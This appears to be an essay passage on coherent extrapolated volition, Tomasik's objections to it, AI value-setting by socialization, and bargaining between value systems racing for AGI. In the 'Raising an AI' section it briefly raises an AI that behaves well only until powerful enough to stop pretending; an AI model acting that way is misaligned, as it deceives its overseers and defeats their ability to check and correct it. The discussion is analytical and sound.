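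Yudkowsky thinks coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) accommodates moral realism. If some argument would convince every open-minded person, people's extrapolated selves would accept it and the AI would act on it, though he doubts that such an argument exists. CEV would miss a moral truth that didn't move humans even after reflection, but human programmers would have trouble recognizing such a truth anyway.

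### Many ways to improve a person

In *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity*, Tomasik objects that CEV has no unique result. Every experience changes the brain, so someone has to decide which changes count as learning. Reading moral philosophy presumably does and brain damage doesn't, but psychedelic mushrooms, moving music and powerful sermons are less clear. For any moral view X, one possible way to idealize people is to update them to X. Ruling out even that requires a standard for good reflection, and Tomasik thinks any such standard is ultimately arbitrary.

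The order in which people have experiences may also affect the values they settle on. People often give extra weight to what they hear first or last, and ten books can be read in more than 3.6 million orders. Tomasik compares this to sledding on fresh snow, where later runs tend to fall into the first tracks. He expects that people who studied philosophy, biology or international relations would settle into different stable views. He doesn't think there is a fact about what we really want apart from such influences.

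Unlike the leaf, people have preferences about what changes their minds. Most would disown a view they got from a blow to the head but keep one they got from learning a fact. Tomasik replies that these preferences could be idealized too, but we would then need a procedure for idealizing them, another for choosing that procedure, and so on without end.

Yudkowsky agrees that people need some definition of wisdom before they can ask their wiser selves to define it. He would have programmers begin with a reasonable procedure, use it to find out which procedure people would prefer, and repeat until the answer stopped changing. This stops the regress in practice, but more than one procedure may be stable in this way. Even the procedure "update to view X" is stable if X includes approval of it.

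### Whose wishes count?

CEV starts with every human now alive, and Tomasik sees no principled reason for this. It could include our ancestors on the African savanna, whatever intelligent species might have evolved if the dinosaurs had survived, aliens, or artificial minds that care only about sorting pebbles.

Yudkowsky wants to include all humans because he thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and because he wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. If al-Qaeda programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future, he would advise them to distrust their present selves and include everyone, and he thinks they would have to give him the same advice. This is a good argument among people who might otherwise fight each other, but it gives them much less reason to include anyone who can't fight back.

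Tomasik objects that CEV seems to require agents who can discuss ethics and respond to arguments, which would exclude most animals even though they have emotions and implicit desires. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated humans decide whether to give chimpanzees a say in the next round.

Yudkowsky also concedes a much worse possibility, that if only 20% of people turned out to be kind, the other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He refuses to prevent this by building rights into the program, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He suggests that the design might need a Last Judge, a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off. Somebody whose main concern is extreme suffering would have reason to worry about relying so heavily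 on one person.

### Moral views that harden with age

Tomasik also doubts that further learning would change most adults' moral views much. In his experience, changing them is almost impossible after about age 25. He was already convinced by age 19 that reducing extreme suffering is overwhelmingly important, which remains his central conviction. He suggests that people may imprint on moral views during a critical period, much as early experience can shape sexual attraction. Nobody expects billions of people raised in different places to agree on the ideal partner after enough discussion, although they do share some tastes.

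If the AI started its extrapolation from people as adults, many of their views might already be fixed. Rerunning their lives from childhood would instead make the results depend on which ideas they met first.

The evidence for moral imprinting is thin, since Tomasik relies mostly on anecdotes. He mentions exceptions such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who changed his version of utilitarianism late in his career. He also points out that some stubbornness is rational, because people who have seen a lot of evidence should respond less to each new piece. We can infer little about an idealized 50-year-old from how hard it is to persuade a real one, since the AI could model the idealized one with a more flexible brain, though how flexible to make it would be another arbitrary choice.

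### Living with several answers

Yudkowsky anticipates that CEV might have several endpoints. He suggests that the AI could survey them and check whether humane philosophers would see one as clearly best. If several were stable and satisfactory, his answer is "okay. Whatever", as long as we end up somewhere nice to live. He adds that small accidents shape history anyway, and that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could change the outcome.

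This is a good answer if everyone would find all the endpoints acceptable. But a world could be nice for everyone with a vote and still contain the tortured beings Yudkowsky describes, which Tomasik would count as a disaster.

Tomasik proposes starting from many different minds, idealizing them in many ways and seeing which moral views recur. This could eliminate views that rarely survive reflection, and the AI could give more weight to the common ones. But the result would depend on the sample. Tomasik guesses that arbitrary minds would end up wanting to increase suffering about as often as reduce it. He thinks most would want to reduce it if the sample reflected how often evolution produces each kind of mind, because norms against suffering should be common across societies. So the choice of sample would settle the question he cares about most, and he would have to make that choice using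 the values he already has.

Tomasik calls CEV an admirable goal and likes that it encourages cooperation, because people can agree on it instead of fighting. But he isn't sure it is what he wants. Yudkowsky's position is somewhat similar. He says that CEV has no moral authority, that he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with the result, and that implementing it is just his attempt "not to be a jerk".

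They differ more over what counts as an acceptable loss. Yudkowsky says that if CEV overrides a principle he later comes to hold, that is still better than being dead. Survival may be less of a consolation to Tomasik, who sees a 72% chance that human-inspired colonization of space would cause more suffering than it prevents.

### Does the objection reach his own moral uncertainty?

Tomasik's own probabilities for moral views depend on what he would think after more reflection. This is idealization applied to one person, so his objections to CEV apply here too. Suppose he would have an 80% chance of deciding that elephants count equally with humans if he studied philosophy, and a 20% chance if he studied biology. Giving the two courses of study equal weight yields

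0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Giving philosophy three times as much weight as biology yields

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

No fact about elephants tells him which weights to use. His probability depends partly on how he chooses to reflect.

Tomasik can accept this more easily than the designers of an AI can. He needs only a procedure he is happy with, and he has argued that a preference can be worth keeping even if it arose by accident. Once he has chosen a procedure, what it would lead him to value is a factual question, and he can be unsure of the answer. Designers would have to choose for billions of people who might prefer other procedures.

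Moral imprinting causes more trouble for Tomasik's definition. If adults hardly ever change their moral views, the definition implies that they should be almost certain of whatever they already believe, because they would probably still believe it after more thought, even if only out of stubbornness. He could avoid this by considering what a younger, more flexible version of himself would conclude, but then he would have to explain why those conclusions should guide him now.

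### Including animals, or letting moral views bargain

*Taking into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings, not just humans. Moret says there are strong reasons in its favour but does not argue that designers should, all things considered, implement it instead of standard CEV. One worry is that the extrapolated wishes of ants might include turning real ants into superhuman minds. Moret also thinks it unlikely but possible that an AI seeking the most coherent result for everyone would cause human extinction.

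The proposal answers Tomasik's complaint about animals but makes idealization harder. A person who learns more can still recognize most of her old concerns, but an ant would need a new mind to follow a moral argument, and whoever designed that mind would supply many of its values. Yudkowsky similarly worries that infants might not want to become ordinary adults if the AI extrapolated them on their own. Defenders of the human-only version can also argue that it is easier to agree on including "every living human" than "every sentient being", because people disagree about which beings are sentient.

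Alignment is the task of making an AI act on the values its designers intend. A parliamentary approach would give seats to delegates for different moral views and have the AI carry out the bargain the delegates reached. The views wouldn't need to converge, and concern for animals could have seats even though animals can't argue. But someone would have to allocate the seats. And as in Tomasik's own moral parliament, no delegate would want to learn anything that might reduce their view's influence. That is a serious drawback in a system that should be able to correct its designers' mistakes.

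### Raising an AI

In 2014, Tomasik was more interested in "socializing" AIs, or teaching them values much as adults teach children. Designers could show them large collections of moral judgments, reward or punish their actions, and have them infer people's goals from behavior. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Tomasik replied that a well-trained AI would use smiles and many other signals to work out why people smile. Designers could also correct its values while it was still too weak to do much damage. In one future he imagined, designers slow an AI's learning as it matures so that its values become fixed, as he thinks adults' values do.

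Tomasik saw checking the results of socialization as a serious problem, and perhaps the biggest single challenge for the approach, because an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Socialization also requires time for trial and error. His median estimate was that human-level AI was about 90 years away, but AI has since advanced much faster than that suggests.

Tomasik prefers to call AI "controlled" rather than "aligned", because "aligned" suggests to him a morally correct target. "Controlled" would also describe an AI run by evil people. He also warned that getting an AI's values almost right could be worse than getting them completely wrong. An AI with random goals has little reason to create anything like a human, but one that almost shares our values might create vast numbers of simulated people and leave out details to save computing power, causing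 many of them to go mad.

He made up some numbers to compare the suffering that the two kinds of AI might cause. Negative numbers represent suffering, and the units are arbitrary.

| Source of suffering, or of its prevention | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering processes inside the AI and its workers | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
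| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Unexpected ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

By this count, human-inspired AI is slightly worse, but elsewhere in the essay Tomasik says that controlled AI seems more likely to be good than bad. His estimates have huge error bars, and the gap between the totals is smaller than most of the larger entries, so they give little reason to prefer either outcome. For people who want to reduce suffering, he scored work on AI control and value loading (giving an AI the goals it will act on) at 4 out of 10. He gave 10 to designing AIs that would cause less suffering if control failed, and 2 to promoting cooperation on AI values, with CEV as an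 example. The 2 was partly because he expected individuals and groups to push their own agendas.

In a later table of quick guesses, from about 2016, Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. He gives a 0.5% probability that people will use a design very close to CEV if they build human-level AI.

Developers in 2026 set models' values largely through training and written guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI says it publishes the document because people need a clear public framework as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. Training a model to follow such a document is much closer to socializing an AI than to CEV.

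## Why compromise with people whose values you reject?

People will disagree about which values an AI should have, however designers give it those values. Some of that disagreement is about facts, which Tomasik expects to be the easier part. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that one person's belief is evidence for everybody else. If you think there are about 180 countries and your friend thinks there are 210, you both have a reason to move towards the middle, 195, which happens to be the US State Department's count. He also relies on the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that, roughly, two people who start with the same assumptions about what is likely, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot rationally go on disagreeing.

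Tomasik has no similar argument for values. When a deep ecologist tells him that she loves wild ecosystems, predators included, he learns what she values, but this doesn't show that his own concern for the prey is mistaken. If there is no moral truth for them to find, they may never agree, however much they learn. They can still fight or bargain. Bargaining, like coherent extrapolated volition, is an alternative to fighting, but it doesn't require anyone to work out what humanity would want on reflection.

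Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the future, defends a similar view of moral disagreement in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The paper compares moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Most people now agree that health and wealth are good, because they help with almost any goal. People may agree much less once they are rich enough to pursue their final goals directly. To converge, even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would need to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

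Forethought doubts that moral realism would lead people to agree. The correct morality might strike most people as alien, and they might learn it without wanting to act on it. So the case for bargaining doesn't depend on anti-realism, though realists can hope to settle more disagreements by argument. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), Tomasik says that if everyone were a modest realist and knew what everyone else believed, there would in theory be no moral disagreement, only shared uncertainty. He is less sure which view makes people more cooperative in practice. Realists have often persecuted those they thought were wrong, but an anti-realist may see no reason to care more about her neighbor's objections than about those of an alien who wants to sort pebbles.

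### A race between two value systems

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in it, even if that means eliminating most habitats. They are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and the winner will be able to impose its values on the future. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If their chances are equal, fighting is worth

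0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

to each of them.

They could make a deal instead. The welfarists might remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations designed not to suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get about 60% of the value of complete victory for certain, instead of an average of 50%.

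The extra value comes from the two sides caring most about different things. The ecologists would rather keep big, majestic animals than vast numbers of termites, so the welfarists can prevent a lot of suffering while the ecologists lose little that they value. If one agent wanted only paperclips and another wanted only staples, and each valued every extra one as much as the last, they would gain nothing by agreeing to split the universe, unless somebody designed a staple with room for paperclips inside.

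Compromise doesn't require either side to respect the other's values. Tomasik says it is important "even when you don't care in the slightest" about what other factions want. He has serious reservations about colonizing space, but would let others pursue it and hopes they would maintain safeguards against suffering in return.

The philosopher Simon May argued in 2005 that the only reasons for moral compromise are pragmatic ones, such as political stability, not principled ones. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* argues against him. Tomasik doesn't have to take a side, because his reasons are pragmatic, but a purely pragmatic reason to keep a deal lasts only as long as keeping it is beneficial.

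### When one side is stronger

Now give the ecologists an 80% chance of winning. Without a deal, the welfarists can expect 20 and the ecologists 80, so the disagreement point is (20, 80). Let x be a deal's value to the welfarists and y its value to the ecologists. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that the best possible deals lie on the curve

y = 100 − x²/100.

Many points on this curve are better than fighting for both sides. To choose one, he uses the Nash solution, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do for one person's moral views, and picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains:

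(x − 20)(y − 80).

These are some of the values he calculates:

| Value to welfarists (x) | Value to ecologists (y) | Product of gains |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 96 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.24 | 79.44 |
| 30 | 91 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 118.16 |
| 38 | 85.56 | 100.08 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 0 |

Tomasik therefore puts the bargain at about (34, 88). For the exact answer, substitute the curve for y and set the derivative of the product to zero. This gives

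3x² − 40x − 2,000 = 0,

so x is about 33.3 and y about 88.9. The welfarists would like this deal as much as a one-in-three chance of complete victory, although their real chance is only one in five.

The Nash solution gives the same deal whatever scale each side uses to measure its values, so it needs no common unit and avoids the moral two-envelopes problem. Scoring each side from 0 to 100 resembles the zero-one rule that Tomasik rejects for moral uncertainty, but here the scoring only makes the numbers easier to read.

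Unlike the views in a moral parliament, two factions in a race have a real disagreement point, which is what would happen if they fought. But they may disagree about their odds of winning. If the ecologists think they have an 80% chance but the welfarists think the odds are even, the welfarists will demand at least 50. On the curve, the ecologists can then get at most 75, less than the 80 they expect from fighting, so no deal satisfies both. Tomasik suggests that such disagreements may help explain why animals fight when they could divide the prize, and why opposed charities don't agree to cancel out their campaigns.

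A side may also hold out because it expects to grow stronger. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could become much larger, so he would not settle early for too little. He compares this to a startup deciding whether to sell, and admits that waiting can go badly. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

### Why help a rival?

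Most cooperation is less formal than this. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik imagines a university fair where one club promotes the text editor Emacs and another promotes its rival, Vi. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it counts each of its rival's signups as minus half a point. An hour spent organizing the fair brings each club 10 signups. If a club spends the hour on its own booth instead, it gets 15 and its rival gets none.

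If both clubs help organize, each gets 20 signups and scores 20 − 20/2 = 10. If neither helps, each gets 15 signups and scores 15 − 15/2 = 7.5. If only the Emacs club helps, it gets 10 signups and the Vi club gets 25, so the Emacs club scores 10 − 25/2 = −2.5 and the Vi club scores 25 − 10/2 = 20. The table lists the Emacs club's score first.

| | Vi helps organize | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---:|---:|
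| **Emacs helps organize** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

The two clubs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does, even though each thinks the other does harm.

Tomasik's main reason to help is that the fair will probably happen again, so a club that shirks this year can expect its rival to shirk next year. People also feel grateful to those who help them, talk about who behaves fairly and pick up norms from one another. His rule is to help other value systems when it does them a lot of good and requires little sacrifice from you, and to stop if they don't cooperate. He would follow it even in secret, since a single slip could damage his reputation, though he admits there may be "a little bit of faith" in this.

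Moral uncertainty plays only a small part in Tomasik's argument for compromise. You might come to share your rivals' values, and their holding those values is some evidence of what you would think after more reflection. He says this adds "some additional oomph", but that his other reasons are strong enough without it. By his argument, an Emacs supporter who is certain that Vi is worthless should still help with the fair.

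These are good reasons to compromise for clubs and charities that will keep dealing with each other. They are weaker in a race for AGI, which Tomasik calls a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He points out that the two sides would have many chances to cooperate or defect during the race, but after the last chance the loser may have no way to retaliate.

### Trading with people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) applies a similar idea to everyday life. He defines moral trade as trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul eats meat and gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better as a result.

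Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Since their donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

Ord thinks it makes no difference to the theory whether moral disagreements are more like differences in belief or in desire. Tomasik and a moral realist could therefore make the same trade for the same reasons.

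Such trades are difficult because they depend on trust. Paul could show Victoria that he has stopped eating meat, but she can't know whether he would have stopped anyway, and he may not know either. Someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might even start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to one main US party against donations to the other and send the money to charity instead, but it shut down before making any trades, presumably because of legal doubts.

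### Who speaks for the animals?

Animals can't bargain. Paul's new diet helps them only because Victoria cares about them, and under the deal in the even race between ecologists and welfarists, 40% of the suffering wild animals would remain. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on moral multiplicity, Tomasik writes that power-weighted compromise feels unfair to the weak and voiceless, and that only humans who happen to sympathize with animals represent them. He thinks such a compromise is usually the best anyone can hope for, but he doesn't want to start feeling that might makes right.

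Tomasik is wise to resist that feeling. He considers a farmer who believes that Black Americans should be slaves, and says a compromise with the farmer would be more than 99% anti-slavery because opponents of slavery have nearly all the power. In a slave society, the same rule of weighting views by power would favor the slaveholders. Tomasik can reply that he uses the rule to predict what bargains people can reach, not to decide what is good. But then anyone who cares about the powerless has reason to change who holds power as well as to make deals with those who have it.

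Forethought also worries that if only a few people hold power, fewer moral views will be represented in any bargain, and the best ones may be missing. Majority rule is a problem too, because a majority can ban something it doesn't especially value, even if a minority values it enormously.

Estimates of how much compromise would reduce suffering are very uncertain. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), Tomasik imagines two superpowers racing to build AI. Suffering would total X if one won and 1.02X if the other did, for an average of 1.01X. He supposes that a compromise would lower this to 1.009X, a reduction of about 0.1%. After many more guesses, he estimates that a dollar spent promoting compromise would prevent about 150 days of suffering. Changing one of those guesses raises the estimate to 40,000 years.

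### Agents who would rather gamble

Not everyone gains from a guaranteed share. Imagine an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Let M be all the matter available for building one. A 50% chance of getting all of it is worth

0.5 × M² = M²/2,

whereas half of it for certain is worth only

(M/2)² = M²/4.

This agent would rather fight than compromise, but Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Many people are closer to the opposite extreme. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself, for example, could get nearly everything she wants from a tiny share of the universe.

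Forethought thinks that people who become extremely rich may quickly satisfy such modest wants and spend the rest of their wealth on goals whose value grows in proportion to the resources spent on them. Half the universe for certain is then worth as much to them as a 50% chance of all of it. Two people with such goals can still gain if they find something they both value, but Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates that this would at most double what each gets. The gains can be far larger if many people share a goal.

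Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each would value a galaxy full of simulations of herself at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilizations at 1, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. If they act separately, they all simulate themselves and get 1,000 each. If they all create happy civilizations instead, each gets

1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000,

which is 1,000 times as much. Forethought calls something that many people want to exist for moral reasons a moral public good.

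Anyone who simulated herself while everyone else kept the agreement would get slightly more: 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. So everyone has a reason to cheat, like the clubs at the fair. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem. It tentatively favors spreading power widely and having governments tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. However, spreading power would reduce spending on these goods for some kinds of preferences.

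People might also agree on something bad. One of Forethought's examples is punishing wrongdoers excessively. Someone who cares most about extreme suffering would prefer that such people fail to cooperate.

### Threats and broken promises

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Forethought imagines that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care about them, gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

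The Nash solution does not protect people like Bob. Return to the race in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and suppose they threaten to create so much extra animal suffering if they win that the welfarists would value defeat at −25 instead of 0. If the welfarists believe them, fighting is now worth

0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × 100 = 0

to the welfarists. As long as the threat costs the ecologists nothing, the disagreement point moves from (20, 80) to (0, 80), and the bargain moves from about (33.3, 88.9) to (25.8, 93.3). The ecologists get a better deal without having to harm a single extra animal.

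It would be much worse if people carried out their threats. Forethought thinks that on views that give bad outcomes extra weight, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. It adds that better coordination might make groups easier to threaten, and that people focused on preventing bad outcomes would bear the risk without getting as much of the benefit. This is a serious problem for Tomasik, who calls promoting compromise one of the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering.

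Even without threats, whoever wins the race may break the deal. Tomasik recognizes that agreements are much harder to maintain once one faction controls everything and has no opposition left. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines this problem using the US and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of winning a race that would leave the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that going from 1 to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed

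√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

A deal to split the resources would give each country 5,000, or 50 times as much.

Both countries want this deal while neither knows who will win, but a country that pulls ahead will have a strong reason to break it. Forethought suggests that they could grow at the same pace so that neither gains a decisive advantage, or jointly build an AI-controlled military to enforce the agreement. The essay is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but nobody has tested such methods, and countries that sign early may not understand what they are giving away. But the expected gains from a deal shrink as it becomes clearer who will win, which counts against Tomasik's plan to wait while his movement grows.

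Tomasik suggests a cruder way to make compromise last, in which people adopt some of each other's values. If the ecologists and the welfarists all came to care half about wild nature and half about animal welfare, whoever won would do roughly what the deal required, and nobody would have to enforce it. He thinks religious tolerance may have arisen partly as a response to Europe's wars of religion. Adopting each other's values could work, but it requires much more of people than the original bargain did, because the welfarists would have to start caring about something they now reject.
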